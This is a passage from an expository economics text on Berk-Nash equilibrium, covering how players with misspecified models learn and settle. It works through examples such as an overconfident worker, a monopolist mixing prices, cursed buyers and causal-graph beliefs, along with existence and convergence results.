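The monopolist example also shows that an equilibrium may require mixing even when there is only one player. A player with correct beliefs and no opponents always has a single action at least as good as any mixture, but the monopolist finds each price attractive only if she doesn't charge it too often. She can mix without randomizing. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo interpret the probability as a long-run frequency, so she switches between the prices and charges 10 in one period out of 36. The definition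 leaves open whether learning would bring her to that frequency.

Her mistake costs her little, since she earns 66.67 on average instead of 68. She could see the mistake in her records, where sales at the high price are far below what she expects, but the other demand curves in her model fit those records worse.

### An overconfident worker

A wrong model can also produce a belief that fits the equilibrium data perfectly. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who overrate their own ability and use their results to learn about something else, such as their teammates' talent or the return to hard work. In one case, an employee or student sees promotions or grades but doesn't know how much effort affects them.

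In a simple version, the worker chooses an effort e, which costs him e²/2. His output is

(ability + e) × return + noise

where the noise is normal and averages zero. His ability is 1 and the return is 1. He is certain that his ability is 2, and he tries to learn the return, r.

Given a belief r, he expects a payoff of (2 + e)r − e²/2, which is highest at e = r. Ability does not affect this choice, because it adds the same amount to his output however hard he works. If someone told him that the return was 1, he would choose the optimal effort of 1 despite his overconfidence. His overconfidence can harm him only through what he infers about the return.

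At effort e, his true average output is 1 + e, while he expects (2 + e)r. The best-fitting return makes the two equal:

r = (1 + e) ÷ (2 + e)

This is always less than 1. He produces less than a person of ability 2 would, and since he can't doubt his ability, he concludes that the return is low. In equilibrium e equals r, which gives e(2 + e) = 1 + e, or e² + e − 1 = 0. The only positive solution is e = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. He works 38 per cent less than he should, and his average payoff is 1.427 instead of 1.5.

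At this effort he expects to produce 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618 on average, and his true average is 1 + 0.618 = 1.618. He is also right about the noise, so he assigns every possible output its true probability and the KL divergence is zero. Unlike the monopolist, he could compare his forecasts with his results for years and find no discrepancy.

He mispredicts his output at other levels of effort. At an effort of 1, he would expect to produce 1.854 but would produce 2 on average. He still wouldn't learn the true return from this, because he thinks his ability is 2, and the return that best explains his average output is then 2/3. At an effort of 10, the best-fitting return would be 11/12. The error in his estimate shrinks as effort grows, because his ability then accounts for a smaller share of his output, but it never disappears.

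Heidhues and colleagues describe the equilibrium in terms of surprise. A belief is stable if a person who acts on it gets, on average, the output he expects. For the worker, the average surprise at belief r is (1 + r) − (2 + r)r, or 1 − r − r². It is negative when r is above 0.618, so he is disappointed and lowers his estimate. Below 0.618 he is pleasantly surprised and raises it. They proved that cases like this have only one stable belief, as long as the marginal cost of effort doesn't rise more and more slowly.

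They call this kind of learning self-defeating. Suppose the worker starts with the correct belief that the return is 1, and changes his effort only after seeing many results. At an effort of 1 he expects to produce 3 but produces 2, so he concludes that the return is 2/3 and cuts his effort to 2/3. His output then falls by more than his new belief predicts, so he lowers both his estimate and his effort to 0.625, then to 0.619, and so on towards 0.618. If his employer had fixed his effort at 1, his estimate would have stayed at 2/3, so being able to act on what he learns makes both his belief and his work worse.

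The effect grows with his overconfidence. If he thought his ability was 5, he would end up with an effort of 0.236. Heidhues and colleagues also found that, in a broad class of cases, people end up further from the right choice when a wrong choice hurts results more. Suppose a policymaker's results equal her ability plus the state of the economy, minus k times the gap between her policy and the one that suits that state. If she overrates her ability by 1, she ends up underestimating the economy by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. The error is larger than 1 because her unsuitable policy worsens the results, and she blames the economy for that too.

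Heidhues and colleagues assume that the worker never doubts his ability. This may seem extreme, but they defend it with psychological evidence that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also analyse a variant in which a person is uncertain about his ability but sees his own contribution too favourably. He becomes overconfident, and his belief about the outside world ends up the same as if he had been certain from the start.

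### Why an equilibrium exists

Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game in their framework, not just the monopolist's problem, has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They assume finitely many actions, a closed and bounded set of parameters, and probabilities that vary continuously with the parameter. They also need a condition on hypotheses that assign zero probability to some events.

Nash's proof doesn't apply directly to Berk-Nash equilibrium. It relies on Kakutani's theorem, which requires the set of best responses to be convex, so that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. This holds in a Nash equilibrium because the strategies fix what each player believes, and if two actions are both best given the same belief, so is any mixture of them. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, several hypotheses may fit equally well and different actions may be best under different ones,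 so a mixture of those actions may not be a best response.

Suppose a farmer's records fit a wet climate and a dry climate equally well. Rice would earn her 10 in a wet climate and nothing in a dry one, sorghum would do the reverse, and maize would earn 6 in either. Rice is optimal if she is sure the climate is wet, and sorghum if she is sure it is dry. But no belief makes it optimal to plant rice half the time and sorghum half the time. She would have to expect the two crops to earn the same, which means giving the two climates equal probability. Each crop would then earn 5 on average, so she would prefer maize.

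Esponda and Pouzo get round this in three steps. They first add a small random bonus to each action's payoff, and the player privately sees these bonuses just before she chooses. Exact ties then have probability zero, so each belief leads to definite probabilities for her actions, and these change smoothly as her belief changes. John Harsanyi had used random payoffs in a similar way in 1973. The bonuses alone don't make the set of best responses convex. As the farmer's belief moves from wet to dry, her choice shifts from mostly rice to mostly maize to mostly sorghum, without passing through an even mixture of rice and sorghum.

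The next step is to find a fixed point among beliefs instead of strategies. Any choice of one belief per player determines the strategies, and the strategies determine each player's best-fit set. Each player could then hold any belief that gives their best-fit set probability one. These beliefs form a convex set, because if two beliefs give probability one to the same set of parameters, so does any average of them. An extension of Kakutani's theorem by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg then guarantees that some combination of beliefs leads back to itself. The strategies that go with those beliefs are an equilibrium of the game with bonuses.

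Finally, they let the bonuses shrink to zero and show that the equilibria have a limit point that is an equilibrium of the original game. For example, suppose the difference between the monopolist's two bonuses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Her equilibrium probability of charging the high price is 0.168 when the scale is 10, 0.033 when it is 1, and 0.0283 when it is 0.1. As the scale shrinks to zero, the probability approaches 1/36, or about 0.0278.

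### When a hypothesis rules out something that happens

The remaining condition concerns hypotheses that give zero probability to possible events. Esponda and Pouzo use a small example to show why they need this condition. A player chooses between two actions, A and B, and considers only two parameters.

Suppose a workshop owner chooses each day between two machines. Machine A earns 0.5 a day and machine B earns 1, but neither earns anything on a day with a breakdown. The table gives the probability of a breakdown.

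| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Hypothesis θ₁ | 0 | 3/4 |
| Hypothesis θ₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under θ₁, machine A earns 0.5 a day and B earns 0.25 on average, so she prefers A. Under θ₂, A earns 0.375 and B earns 0.75, so she prefers B.

If she uses machine A with any positive probability, it sometimes breaks down. θ₁ assigns zero probability to this, so its KL divergence is infinite and θ₂ is the best fit. But if she believed θ₂, she wouldn't use A at all. If she uses only machine B, θ₁ is the best fit because it predicts B's breakdowns perfectly and θ₂ doesn't. But if she believed θ₁, she would switch to A. No strategy is optimal given the belief it produces, so this problem has no Berk-Nash equilibrium.

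For the monopolist, too, each price makes the other look better, but she can settle on a mix of the two. As she charges the high price more often, her best-fitting belief changes gradually and passes through a point where the prices seem equally good. The workshop owner's belief jumps as soon as she uses machine A at all, because an infinite divergence multiplied by any positive probability, however small, is still infinite.

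Esponda and Pouzo therefore require the model to contain, arbitrarily close to every hypothesis, one that gives positive probability to everything that can happen. The workshop owner's model would satisfy this if she also considered hypotheses in which machine A breaks down on, for example, any share of days up to 1 per cent, while B breaks down on three quarters of days. There is then an equilibrium in which she uses machine A on about 48 per cent of days. At that frequency, the hypothesis with a 1 per cent breakdown rate for A fits exactly as well as θ₂. She gives the 1 per cent hypothesis a probability of about 0.6, which makes the two machines seem equally profitable.

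If the highest rate she could imagine for A were one in a million, she would use A on about 16 per cent of days. As that limit falls to zero, so does her use of A. At zero the equilibrium no longer exists, because θ₂ fits worse than θ₁ once she has stopped using A.

A simpler condition would ban any hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that can happen. Esponda and Pouzo don't use it because it would exclude some ordinary beliefs, such as a player's belief that her opponent always takes the same action. Under their condition she can hold that belief, as long as she can also imagine that the opponent occasionally does something else.

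The 2016 theorem doesn't cover the overconfident worker, who can choose any effort from a continuous range. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extends the existence result to continuous sets of actions, for a single decision maker whose circumstances may change from period to period. The extension is difficult because the KL divergence depends on the ratio of true to hypothesised probability. This ratio is bounded in finite problems when the hypothesis allows for every outcome that can occur, but it is often unbounded in continuous ones. For example, if the true distribution is normal with variance 4 and the hypothesised one is normal with variance 1, the ratio grows without limit as outcomes become more extreme.

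Anderson and colleagues handled this with nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that works with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. They treated a continuous problem as a finite one with an infinitely large number of points, applied the reasoning for finite problems, and carried the result back to the continuous problem. Their theorems also cover payoffs and random shocks without upper or lower limits, which are common in models of saving and of asset prices.

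## When Berk-Nash equilibrium coincides with older equilibrium concepts

Nash, self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium differ only in how they tie players' beliefs to experience. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020), in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, use this to put self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium in one framework for very large populations, such as commuters who choose a bridge into the city every morning. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a commuter's belief about the traffic must match whatever he observes of it. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, he considers a fixed set of traffic patterns and believes the one that best fits what he observes. If the set contains the actual pattern, the best fit also matches his observations, so the two requirements can agree, and Esponda and Pouzo worked out when they do.

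### Correct specification and identification

A player's model may contain the truth when the others play one way and not when they play another, because the true probabilities depend on what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo therefore define correct specification relative to the strategies σ. A game is correctly specified given σ if every player's model contains a parameter θ with

Qθ(y | s, x) = Qσ(y | s, x)

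for every consequence y, signal s and action x, including actions she never takes.

By this definition, a model can leave out something important and still be correctly specified. Each of the two firms overlooks the other's price q. But as long as q stays fixed, a firm's average sales are a − bp, with a = 12 + q and b = 2. The firm's model contains this pair, so one of its hypotheses correctly predicts the effect of every price it could charge.

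The instructor's model, by contrast, doesn't contain the truth under any strategy. Esponda and Pouzo note that she would correct her mistake if she also estimated what share of the first performance carries over to the second. She would learn that the share is zero and that her feedback has no effect.

The second property concerns cases where several parameters fit equally well. A game is weakly identified given σ if each player's best-fit parameters all make the same predictions about the consequences of the actions she takes. It is strongly identified if they make the same predictions about the consequences of every action, including those she doesn't take. Two parameters that imply the same probabilities count as one.

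When both firms charge 6, the game is weakly but not strongly identified. The hypotheses 12 − p and 18 − 2p both predict sales of 6 at the current price, but at a price of 4.5 the first predicts 7.5 and the second 9. A misspecified model can have the same property. If the monopolist always charges 10, her best-fitting demand curves predict the same sales at that price but different sales at 2. Even weak identification fails for the observer who thinks a fair coin lands heads with probability either 0.25 or 0.75, because her two hypotheses fit equally well but make different predictions about the tosses she watches.

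### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

The proofs of the main results need only one fact about the weighted KL divergence K(σ, θ). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when θ gives the true probabilities for every action the player takes. KL divergence is minus the average logarithm of the ratio of hypothesised to true probability, weighted by the true probabilities. The average ratio is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the average logarithm is also at most zero, and the divergence is at least zero.

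Suppose first that σ is a Nash equilibrium and the game is correctly specified given σ. Each player's model then contains a parameter θ* that gives the true probabilities. Its divergence is zero, so it belongs to her best-fit set. If she is certain of θ*, her strategy is optimal given her belief, because it is a best response to the true probabilities. Therefore σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium of a correctly specified game. Since θ* has zero divergence, every best-fit parameter must also have zero divergence, and therefore gives the true probabilities for the actions the player takes. Averaging over these parameters gives the same probabilities, so her belief is correct on path. Her strategy is optimal given that belief, so σ is a self-confirming equilibrium.

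If the game is also strongly identified, the best-fit parameters match θ* even for actions she doesn't take. Her belief is then correct about every action available to her, and σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument also shows that a correctly specified game is always weakly identified. It may not be strongly identified, however, as in the example of the two firms. Both firms charging 6 is a Berk-Nash and a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because each firm can believe that its sales are 12 − p. If one firm sometimes charged other prices while its competitor stayed at 6, only 18 − 2p would fit its sales, and it would want to cut its price.

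A self-confirming equilibrium isn't always a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even in a correctly specified game, because a player's model may exclude the off-path belief that supports it. For example, the peasant eats his seed corn, worth 1, because he thinks the ruler would seize the whole harvest, when in fact she would leave him 3. Let θ be the probability that she takes everything, and suppose the only alternative he considers is that she leaves him 3. If his model allows any θ from 0 to 1, he can believe that θ is 1, since he never plants and so never sees evidence against it. If his model allows only values up to 1/2, it still contains the truth, θ = 0, but he must expect at least 1.5 from planting, so eating the corn is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

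Esponda and Pouzo's converse is therefore weaker. It states that every self-confirming equilibrium is a Berk-Nash equilibrium under some correctly specified model, such as one that contains every possible distribution of consequences.

### A wrong theory of inflation that leaves policy unchanged

The macroeconomist Thomas Sargent studied a government with a mistaken theory of inflation in 1999, and Esponda and Pouzo use a version of his example. Unemployment U falls below its normal level only when inflation e is higher than the public expected. With a normal level of 5 per cent and an effect of one half, for instance,

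U = 5 − 0.5 × (e − expected inflation) + shock

The government overlooks expectations. It thinks that inflation itself reduces unemployment, according to

U = θ₁ − θ₂e + shock

and it tries to learn θ₁ and θ₂. It chooses a target for inflation, which it hits only approximately, and wants to keep the average of U² + e² as low as possible. The public knows the government's strategy and forecasts inflation correctly on average.

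Suppose the public expects inflation of 2.5 per cent. The true relation is then U = 6.25 − 0.5e + shock, which the government's model contains, with θ₁ = 6.25 and θ₂ = 0.5. The model also contains the true relation for any other fixed forecast, because the intercept absorbs the missing term. The game is therefore correctly specified, although the government's equation looks wrong. It is also strongly identified, because inflation varies by chance around the target and this reveals the slope of the line.

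Berk-Nash equilibrium must then coincide with Nash equilibrium. Given its belief, the government picks the target x that minimises (6.25 − 0.5x)² + x², which is 2.5, as the public expected. A government that understood the role of expectations and took the public's forecast as given would minimise the same expression, and so choose the same target. Sargent had reached this conclusion for a government that fits its equation by ordinary least squares.

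The government's mistake would matter if the government could change the public's forecast. If it announced an inflation target of zero and the public believed it, unemployment would stay at 5 per cent on average, with no inflation, which is better than the equilibrium. But the mistaken government would expect 6.25 per cent unemployment, so it might not make the announcement. Nash equilibrium doesn't reveal this difference because it compares a player's actions while holding the other players' behaviour fixed.

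The chance variation in inflation is essential. If the government hit its target exactly, its data would contain only one rate of inflation, and every line through that point would fit. It could then believe that inflation has no effect on unemployment and choose a target of zero, or believe that the effect is 1 and choose 5 per cent. Both would be self-confirming equilibria but not Nash equilibria.

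### When the data contradict the belief

If a player's model doesn't contain the truth, her best-fitting belief may be wrong even about the consequences of actions she takes. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), Berk-Nash and self-confirming equilibrium differ when the smallest divergence she can achieve is above zero. Every hypothesis she still considers then mispredicts what she observes after at least one of the actions she takes. Self-confirming equilibrium rules out such beliefs because her own data contradict them, whereas Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that nothing in her model fit better.

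The monopolist's sales contradict her belief, so her play is not self-confirming. The overconfident worker also has a misspecified model, but he predicts his output perfectly at the effort he chooses, so his play is self-confirming. Correct specification is sufficient for a Berk-Nash equilibrium to be self-confirming, but not necessary.

Formenti shows that if players can always work out afterwards what their opponents did, the only belief about the opponents' play that fits the data is the correct one. This removes the mistakes that self-confirming equilibrium allows, but not those of a player whose model excludes the truth, such as a fully cursed player.

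### Analogy-based and fully cursed equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo showed that a combination of strategies is an analogy-based expectation equilibrium if and only if it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which players have a particular kind of model. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, players group situations into classes and expect the same behaviour throughout each class. The result applies to games with finitely many states of the world, where every player sees the state and the others' actions after each round. Each player sorts the states into analogy classes, and her model contains every joint distribution of states and actions in which the others' actions don't depend on the state within a class.

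To see why, consider the probability that one of her hypotheses gives to state ω and actions a after signal s. Because of the assumed independence, it is a product:

(probability of ω given s) × (probability of a in the class that contains ω)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergence splits into two parts that the player can minimise separately. The first is smallest when her probabilities for the states are correct, and the second when her probabilities for the others' actions equal their true average frequencies in each class. These averages are the expectations β(α) in Jehiel's definition, and in both concepts the player chooses a best response to them.

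Fully cursed equilibrium is the case in which a player's analogy classes coincide with her own private information. The result covers only this case, not partly cursed players, for whom χ is between 0 and 1.

This equivalence lets Berk's theorem support a basis in learning for both concepts, but it requires players to ignore an obvious pattern in their data. Suppose each of the two ice-cream sellers could look up where her rival had been on every shift, and the records showed the rival in the park every morning and at the beach every afternoon. A seller whose model excludes any link between place and time of day would still think the rival equally likely to be in either place. If the sellers see only aggregate statistics, as in Jehiel and Koessler's account, even sellers whose models allow such a link can hold this belief, because it is one of many that fit the data. The same play is then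 a self-confirming equilibrium.

Cursed equilibrium and analogy-based expectation equilibrium are also less closely related in games where players move in turn. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) extends cursedness to such games and compares when each concept allows trade. In one case, analogy-based players may trade but sequentially cursed players don't, even though the analogy classes come from the same partition that defines sequential cursed equilibrium.

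### A buyer with different data

Esponda and Pouzo use a trading problem to show how one framework produces several older concepts. A seller asks a price A for an object, and a buyer bids x without knowing A. If A is no higher than x, they trade and the buyer pays her bid. Since the asking price doesn't affect the price the seller receives if they trade, his best strategy is to ask exactly what the object is worth to him.

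For a numerical case, suppose that the seller's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the object is always worth 0.2 more to the buyer. Trade would therefore always be worthwhile. (The 2016 definition requires finitely many possible prices, but with a fine enough grid the results come arbitrarily close to those below.) A bid of x succeeds with probability x, so in each of the next three cases the buyer maximises

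x × (the value she expects to get − x)

and the cases differ only in the value she expects.

A buyer with correct beliefs knows that a bid of x attracts only sellers with values below x. The objects she gets are worth x/2 + 0.2 to her on average, so her expected profit per round is x(0.2 − x/2), which is highest when she bids 0.2 and earns 0.02.

Next, suppose the buyer believes that the asking price and her value are independent, and that she sees both after every round, whether or not she buys. She correctly learns that the average value to her across all objects is 0.7. She then chooses her bid x to maximise x(0.7 − x), which gives 0.35. This is the fully cursed equilibrium. The objects she buys are worth only 0.375 on average, so she earns 0.025 per purchase instead of the 0.35 she expected.

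Now change only what she sees. She has the same model, but learns the value of an object only if she buys it. At an equilibrium bid x*, her purchases are worth x*/2 + 0.2 on average, and she expects the same at any other bid. She therefore maximises

x × (x*/2 + 0.2 − x)

and her best bid is x*/4 + 0.1. This equals x* only if x* = 2/15, or about 0.133. Berk-Nash equilibrium here coincides with Esponda's naive behavioural equilibrium.

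The gap between the bids of 0.35 and 0.133 comes entirely from the buyer's data. With full feedback, her estimate of the value includes the expensive objects she fails to buy, so it stays at 0.7 whatever she bids. With partial feedback, her estimate includes only the cheaper objects whose sellers accept, so it depends on her bid. If she started by bidding 0.35, her purchases would lower her estimate to 0.375 and her bid to 0.1875, then to 0.147, and eventually towards 0.133. Trade continues, unlike in the raider's case, because even an object that is worthless to its seller is worth 0.2 to the buyer.

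| What the buyer assumes | Values she sees | Bid | Actual average profit per round | Older concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | All | 0.2 | 0.0200 | Nash |
| Price and value are independent | All | 0.35 | 0.0088 | Fully cursed |
| Price and value are independent | Only those of objects she buys | 0.133 | 0.0178 | Naive behavioural |
| Independent within the lower and the upper half of values | All | 0.225 | 0.0197 | Analogy-based |

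With the same wrong model, a buyer with full feedback earns about half as much as one with partial feedback. Partial feedback leaves her too cautious, for the same reason as the raider. Full feedback adds an error in the opposite direction, because she then expects the average object when she can buy only the cheaper ones. In this example, the second error is larger.

In the last row of the table, the buyer recognises, but only roughly, that high asking prices go with high values. She thinks price and value are unrelated within the lower half of the objects and within the upper half. This rough understanding is enough to bring her bid close to the optimum.

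Whether the cautious buyer's play is self-confirming also depends on what she observes. In the 2016 version, she sees the asking price as well as the value of what she buys, so the two would rise together in her records. In Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter, she sees only whether she traded and, if so, what the object was worth. Her belief then fits her data perfectly at the bid she makes, and she is wrong only about bids she doesn't make.

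The framework also suggests new ways to combine older concepts. For example, Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who uses analogy classes and learns an item's value only after buying it, a case they found unexplored in the literature.

### Spiegler's causal graphs

In 2016 the economist Ran Spiegler published another general approach, in which a person's model is a causal graph. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects that never form a loop. The person takes the arrows for granted and estimates the strength of each from data. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, explain the approach with Spiegler's "Dieter's Dilemma". A disease causes a harmless symptom, and a dietary supplement hides the symptom without affecting the disease. The true graph is

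supplement → symptom ← disease

but the person takes the symptom for the cause of the disease:

supplement → symptom → disease

Suppose she has the disease half the time, and has the symptom whenever she has the disease and hasn't taken the supplement. The disease costs her 1 and the supplement 1/3. If she takes the supplement half the time, four cases are equally likely:

| | Disease | No disease |
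|---|---|---|
| Supplement | No symptom | No symptom |
| No supplement | Symptom | No symptom |

Everyone with the symptom has the disease, but only one in three people without the symptom does. She thinks the symptom causes this difference. The supplement always prevents the symptom, so she thinks her chance of disease is 1/3 if she takes it. Without it she has the symptom half the time, so she thinks her chance is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3. The supplement seems to reduce her risk by 1/3, which is just worth its cost, so she is willing to keep taking it half the time.

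If she took it less often, a smaller share of the cases without the symptom would involve disease, and the supplement would look more effective. If she took it more often, it would look less effective. Her actual risk of disease is one half whether or not she takes it. She could find this out by comparing the days with and without the supplement, but she never does, because her graph has no direct arrow from supplement to disease.

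In Spiegler's personal equilibrium, every action a person takes is optimal given the beliefs she gets by fitting her causal graph to the data her actions produce. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium for the same reason that analogy-based equilibrium is. Under a causal graph, the probability of the data is a product with one factor per variable, so the KL divergence splits into separate parts, and the observed frequencies minimise each one. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) also places Spiegler's framework within Berk-Nash equilibrium. It notes that when a person's causal model varies at random, the weights in the divergence must come from the strategy she has before she knows which model she will use.

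A wrong graph doesn't always create such a loop between actions and beliefs. Spiegler found a condition under which how often a person acts doesn't affect what she thinks her action does. For every variable that she doesn't regard as a direct result of her action, the action must in fact give no further information about that variable once the causes she recognises for it are known. The supplement example fails this condition because, when the symptom is absent, disease is present in half of the cases with the supplement and in none of the cases without the supplement.

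According to Ambuehl and colleagues, personal equilibrium includes cursed equilibrium as a special case. The cursed buyer's graph lacks the arrow from what the seller knows to the price the seller will accept. They also describe personal equilibrium as closely related to analogy-based and naive behavioural equilibrium.

Spiegler's approach covers mistakes about which variables affect which, and lets the data determine the strength and shape of each effect. The instructor's mistake is instead to insist on a particular formula for how the first performance and the feedback affect the next one. If she used a graph with arrows from both to the next performance, she could discover that neither has any effect. The overconfident worker knows what affects his output but has the wrong value for his own ability. Berk-Nash equilibrium covers these cases as well, because its hypotheses can be any set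 of probability distributions that meets the technical conditions.

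## Why play that settles must settle on a Berk-Nash equilibrium

The definition of Berk-Nash equilibrium specifies that a strategy and a belief must fit together, but not how players would arrive at them. In 2016, Esponda and Pouzo used a model of learning to prove that if players learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it can only settle on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

### How the players learn

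In the model, the same players play the same game repeatedly. Each period has a new state of the world and new signals, drawn at random and independently of the past. Each player starts with a belief that gives some weight to every region of her parameter set, and updates it after each period from her own signals, actions and consequences. She is myopic, meaning she always takes the action with the highest expected payoff in the current period, even if another action would teach her something useful for later.

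She also believes that her environment is stationary, meaning that the same action after the same signal always leads to each consequence with the same probability. This is true for the monopolist, but in a game with several players it is another error in her model while the others are still learning. The error disappears if everyone's behaviour settles. Because of this belief, she never tries to influence what the others will do later.

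### Why beliefs move to the best-fit set

Berk's theorem is about independent draws from a fixed distribution. A player's data don't have this form, because what she saw yesterday affects what she does today, and so what she sees today. Esponda and Pouzo had to extend the theorem to such data.

The idea is easiest to see with one player and no signals. After t periods, the odds between two hypotheses depend on the average log ratio of each:

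L(θ) = (1/t) Σ log [Q(y | x) / Qθ(y | x)]

where the sum runs over the t actions x she has taken and the consequences y that followed. The hypothesis with the lower average gains. She chooses x in the light of earlier data, but chance draws y afterwards from Q(· | x), whatever her reason for choosing x. Each log ratio therefore equals the KL divergence at x plus a random deviation, and the expected deviation is zero given everything that happened before. The running total of these deviations is a martingale under the true probabilities, not just under her own beliefs, and a law of large numbers for martingales implies that their average goes to zero. That leaves

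L(θ) ≈ Σ σₜ(x) KL(Q(· | x) ‖ Qθ(· | x)) = K(σₜ, θ)

where σₜ(x) is the share of the first t periods in which she took action x. If these shares converge to σ, then L(θ) converges to K(σ, θ), and her belief concentrates on the best-fit set Θ(σ).

In the long run, her beliefs depend on how often she took each action, but not on when or why. If the monopolist has charged 10 in one period out of every 100 for a long time, she will believe that average sales are close to 40 − 3.16p, whatever made her pick those periods. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* shows that beliefs follow the best fit even if the share of periods in which she takes each action never settles. The only exception is that a second-best hypothesis can keep some probability if its disadvantage in fit shrinks towards zero as the shares change.

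Data from before behaviour settles normally stop mattering because later data outweigh them. But if a hypothesis rules out something that can happen, a single observation can eliminate it for good. The workshop owner's problem, which has no Berk-Nash equilibrium, is an example of how this can go wrong. She prefers machine A if she believes θ₁, under which A never breaks down, and machine B if she believes θ₂.

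Sooner or later she uses machine A, because B's frequent breakdowns favour θ₁. When A eventually breaks down, she becomes certain of θ₂ and uses only B from then on. B still breaks down on three days in four, as θ₁ predicts, but she can never return to θ₁. Her play has settled, but not on an equilibrium, because θ₁ is the best fit when she uses only B. Esponda and Pouzo's condition for guaranteeing that an equilibrium exists also excludes this case.

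### Why the limit is optimal

Suppose behaviour converges to σ. A player's belief may not converge, since it can keep shifting among hypotheses that fit equally well. But because the parameter set is closed and bounded, her belief approaches a limit μ along some sequence of dates, and μ gives probability one to the best-fit set. On each of those dates she acts optimally given her current belief. If small changes in belief cause only small changes in behaviour, then σ is optimal given μ, and σ and μ satisfy both conditions of the definition.

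The last step is simple when a player ends up taking a single action x. That action is optimal for beliefs arbitrarily close to μ, and expected payoffs change continuously with beliefs, so no other action can be strictly better than x under μ.

The argument also shows why the monopolist can't settle on one price. Suppose she charged 2 in every period from some date on. The odds she gives the demand curve 40 − 3p over her equilibrium belief, 40 − 3.33p, would grow about ninefold every ten periods. Eventually she would be nearly certain of 40 − 3p, and she would switch to 10 because it would look more profitable. If she always charged 10, her data would lead her back to 2. Neither price alone is an equilibrium, so she never stops switching, as Nyarko had found.

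### Why mixed play needs random payoffs

In the monopolist's only equilibrium, she mixes between her two prices, charging 10 with probability 1/36. But if her estimate of the slope is slightly below 10/3, she charges 10 for certain, and if it is slightly above, she charges 2. So even if her estimate converged to 10/3, her probability of charging 10 could keep jumping between zero and one.

Esponda and Pouzo therefore use the same random bonuses as in their existence proof. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps had used such bonuses in 1993 to study how players learn mixed Nash equilibria. The bonuses change every period, so before a player sees hers, she has only some probability of taking each action. Esponda and Pouzo call these probabilities her intended strategy.

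Intended strategies change smoothly with beliefs. For example, with logistic bonuses of scale 1, the monopolist's probability of charging 10 would rise from its equilibrium value of 0.033 to 0.082 if her estimate of the slope fell by 0.01.

The main theorem of 2016 concerns a game with such bonuses. If the players' intended strategies converge to σ with positive probability, then σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium of that game. As the existence proof showed, any limit of such equilibria as the bonuses shrink to zero is an equilibrium of the original game. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo add that the converse, that every equilibrium of the original game is such a limit, holds only under further conditions.

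### Mixing as a long-run frequency

A mixed equilibrium can also be read as the long-run frequency of each action. This reading needs no bonuses or randomisation. In each period, the monopolist either strictly prefers one of the prices or breaks a tie in some fixed way.

The two readings place different demands on beliefs. A single belief must justify the whole mixture if a player intends to randomise, but not if she takes different actions at different times, because she may hold a different belief each time.

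Weak identification removes this difference. Suppose the shares of her actions converge to σ, which includes actions x and x′. The dates when she took x yield a limit belief μ under which x is optimal, and the dates when she took x′ yield a limit belief μ′ under which x′ is optimal. Both beliefs give probability one to the best-fit set. Under weak identification, all best-fit hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions she takes, so x has the same expected payoff under μ as under μ′, and so does x′. Since x is at least as good as x′ under μ, and x′ is at least as good as x under μ′, the two are equally good under both beliefs. Both actions are therefore optimal under the single belief μ.

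The monopolist's problem meets this condition, because only one demand curve fits best whenever she uses both prices. If her frequencies converge, they must converge to 35/36 and 1/36.

### When each action rests on its own belief

Without weak identification, frequencies can converge to a mixture that no single belief supports, as in this version of the farmer's problem. A farmer thinks her climate is either wet or dry. She believes rice succeeds in three years out of four in a wet climate and one year out of four in a dry one, and that the reverse is true of sorghum. A successful crop earns 10 and a failed one earns nothing. Maize always earns 5.5, so growing it gives her no evidence about the climate. In fact, rice and sorghum each succeed in only two years out of five.

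Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.65 that the climate is wet. She expects 5.75 from rice, so she plants it. If the rice fails, the probability falls to 0.38 and she switches to sorghum, from which she now expects 5.59. If the sorghum fails too, the probability returns to 0.65 and she goes back to rice. A success makes her more confident in her current crop and delays the next switch. But each crop fails more often than she expects, so she always switches again, and in the long run she plants each crop in half of the years.

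The wet and dry hypotheses fit this record equally well. She would be willing to plant either rice or sorghum only if she gave both climates the same probability, but then she would expect only 5 from each crop and would prefer maize. Planting rice and sorghum half the time each is therefore not a Berk-Nash equilibrium. She is always confident enough in one climate to reject maize, and she earns 4 a year on average. If she had started with even odds on the two climates, she would have planted maize every year and never changed her mind.

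*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* introduced a broader definition to cover such cases. A distribution of actions σ is a generalised Berk-Nash equilibrium if, for every action x that σ includes, there is a belief μₓ such that

- x maximises expected payoff under μₓ, and
- μₓ gives probability one to the best-fit set Θ(σ).

If the frequencies of a myopic player's actions converge, the limit is always a generalised equilibrium, with or without weak identification.

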